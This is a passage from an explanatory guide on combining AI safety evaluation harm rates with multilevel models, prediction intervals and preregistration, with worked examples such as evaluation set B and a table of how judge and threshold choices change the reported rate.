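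Multilevel models also pull unusual results towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. The six evaluations in set B have harm rates from 10 to 30%, with a tau of 6.5 points and a sampling error of 2.8 points. Partial pooling moves the 10% result to about 11.6%. With 20 test cases instead of 200 and the same tau, it would move to about 16.6%, because an unusual result from a small test is weaker evidence that its prompts or judge are unusual.

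*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. It works on individual scores and can represent repeated runs within questions, questions within topics, and topics within broader domains. It reports a range of probable values for each effect, which helps when a safety rule has a threshold. If the limit is 25%, for example, results of 24.9% and 25.1% should raise much the same concern.

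Luettgau and colleagues say that the method works even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. But before seeing the data, the analyst must choose prior distributions, which are assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be. With only six evaluations, the choice of prior can noticeably change the estimate of tau, so it is worth trying several.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report behind the summary cited earlier, uses similar models to separate differences between prompts from inconsistent answers to the same prompt. This can help evaluators decide whether to write new prompts or repeat old ones. If most of the variation is between prompts, writing new ones will reduce the error more.

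If each evaluation has its own prompts and its own judge, none of these models can separate the effect of harsh prompts from the effect of a strict judge. To separate them, the analyst has to score some of the stored responses with a second judge, as in the proposed many-evaluators study.

Judging also creates dependence. If several corrected rates rely on one labelled sample, any error in that sample affects them all. And judges often score responses in batches, where one verdict can influence the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models this effect and studies the common remedy of shuffling the batches and averaging over several orders.

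### Check for too much and too little spread

The analyst should now calculate Q and publish it with its degrees of freedom and both tail probabilities. It also helps to compare the observed spread with the spread that known differences in method should produce.

Too much spread usually means that the evaluations estimate different quantities or that their judges differ in strictness. The remedy is to report a wider range for the pooled rate, or to pool the evaluations in separate groups if the original plan allowed for that. Dropping the most unusual result reduces the spread without explaining it.

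If the spread is too small, the cheapest checks come first:

1. Recalculate the standard errors by category if the tests fix the number of prompts in each.
2. Look for duplicates. A developer's report and a leaderboard may both quote the same run.
3. Compare the prompts and stored responses. Long responses with identical wording probably come from the same run, and paraphrased prompts can be found by comparing their meaning.
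4. Ask each team which thresholds it tried and when it chose the final one, then recalculate its rate at the others.
5. Rescore all the stored responses with a judge from another developer that no team used.

Rescoring comes last because it takes the most work and its results are easier to interpret after the other checks. If the rates move apart under the new judge, the original agreement depended on the scoring. If they all move to about 30% and stay close together, the agreement comes from the prompts or the model's behaviour, though the level still depends on the judge.

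The analyst should count duplicates once and account for shared prompts in the multilevel model. If a team tuned its threshold to match an earlier result, the analyst should exclude that team's evaluation or use a threshold based on human labels. If no check finds a problem, the agreement may still be due to chance. The analyst should report that the results agreed suspiciously well and avoid presenting the agreement as extra confirmation.

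### Report a range as well as an average

Set B shows what to report when evaluations differ. Its six rates have a variance of 50 squared percentage points. Sampling error accounts for 8 of that, leaving 42 for tau squared, so tau is about 6.5 points. The pooled rate is 20%. Its standard error is √(50/6), or 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 14 to 26%.

That interval is for the average of many evaluations of this kind. Readers often want to know what the next evaluation might find, which requires a prediction interval:

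pooled rate ± t × √(tau² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the pooled rate, and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of evaluations. Six evaluations usually give four degrees of freedom, which makes t about 2.78. The square root is 7.1 percentage points, so the prediction interval runs from about 0% to 40%.

The lower limit comes partly from the method, because a symmetrical interval around 20% can reach zero. The same calculation in log-odds gives a prediction interval of about 7 to 45%, while the confidence interval hardly changes. With either method, a developer could not use set B to promise that a new evaluation would find less than 25% harm, because there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is higher.

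Even these ranges depend on an uncertain tau. With six results as spread out as set B's, the 95% confidence interval for tau runs from about 3 to 17 points. The prediction interval also assumes that the new evaluation resembles the old ones, so an interval based on six single-question tests doesn't apply to a long conversation with a determined attacker.

For set A, the six results between 19 and 21%, the estimated tau is zero and the same formula gives a prediction interval of about 17 to 23%. That interval would be too narrow if the results were correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, even the confidence interval should be wider than that. An analyst who can't rule out correlation should publish the intervals for several values of tau and the correlation, and base any safety claim on the less favourable ones.

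### Plan ahead and publish every setting

Much of this procedure relies on judgment, so an analyst who knows the results could steer the average. Preregistration limits this by having the analyst publish a dated plan before seeing the results. The plan gives the estimand, the rules for including evaluations, the judge correction, the statistical model and what to do if the results agree too closely. The analyst can change the plan later, but the final report has to list and explain each change.

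Committing to an analysis plan in advance works best for models that nobody has tested yet. For existing benchmarks, the analyst has probably seen some of the rates already and should say which ones. Red teaming needs a different kind of plan, because attackers have to adapt to what they find. They can still commit in advance to a budget, a stopping rule and a judge.

The network's guide recommends that evaluators record each change they make when refining a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. Publishing that record would let readers see the settings that a team tried and rejected. Similarly, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main statistical tests for the number of tests and labels the others exploratory.

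The analyst should also show the result for every reasonable combination of judge, threshold and counting rule. Here is an invented example for one set of stored responses:

| Unclear responses count as | Judge 1, low threshold | Judge 1, high threshold | Judge 2, low threshold | Judge 2, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 17% | 12% | 22% | 15% |
| Harmful | 26% | 19% | 33% | 24% |

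A team that published only one of these rates could report anything from 12 to 33% and still describe its method truthfully. With the whole table, readers can see that a claim of less than 25% harm holds for six of the eight combinations and fails only when unclear responses count as harmful and the threshold is low. This does not mean the claim has a 75% chance of being true, because the combinations share the same responses and adding another lenient judge would raise the share that support it.

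People can disagree about what is reasonable, so the plan should list the choices in advance. A keyword rule that treats every apology as a refusal would widen the range without giving readers useful information. When there are too many combinations to run, evaluators can test a sample. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats settings such as prompt templates as draws from a larger population and uses a few trials to estimate how much performance varies between them.

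### Should unlike evaluations be pooled at all?

Some critics would object to averaging harm rates that measure different things. By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them, and the same reasoning applies to averages. They also distinguish describing results from drawing conclusions about a wider population. The average of any six percentages correctly describes those six numbers, but it misleads readers who take it as an estimate of how often the model causes harm.

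The practical argument for giving an overall figure is that readers will average the results anyway, as they already do in composite safety scores. If careful analysts refuse to provide a figure, people will use a worse one.

This is a good reason to pool evaluations that differ only in details such as prompt wording or choice of judge, because a prediction interval shows how much those details matter and a reader's own average would not. It is a much weaker reason to pool evaluations of different quantities. Their average would be meaningless whatever statistics were used, and publishing it officially would probably give it more authority than if readers had worked it out themselves.

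People who need a single number can often get one by stating the weights. In an earlier example, attacks succeeded 35% of the time and ordinary requests led to harm 5% of the time, for an average of 20%. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the expected harm rate across all requests is 5.03%. This rate is a well-defined quantity, and anyone who assumes a different share of attacks can recalculate it. A security team still needs the 35% rate instead.

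A table of separate results is better than a pooled rate when the evaluations measure different harms, when nobody can justify the weights, or when a decision depends on the worst category. It is also better with only three or four evaluations, because estimating tau, the between-evaluation standard deviation, is mostly guesswork with so few. Each row should give the estimand, the number of cases, the corrected rate and its interval. The table should have no total row, and a note should explain why the rates can't be averaged.
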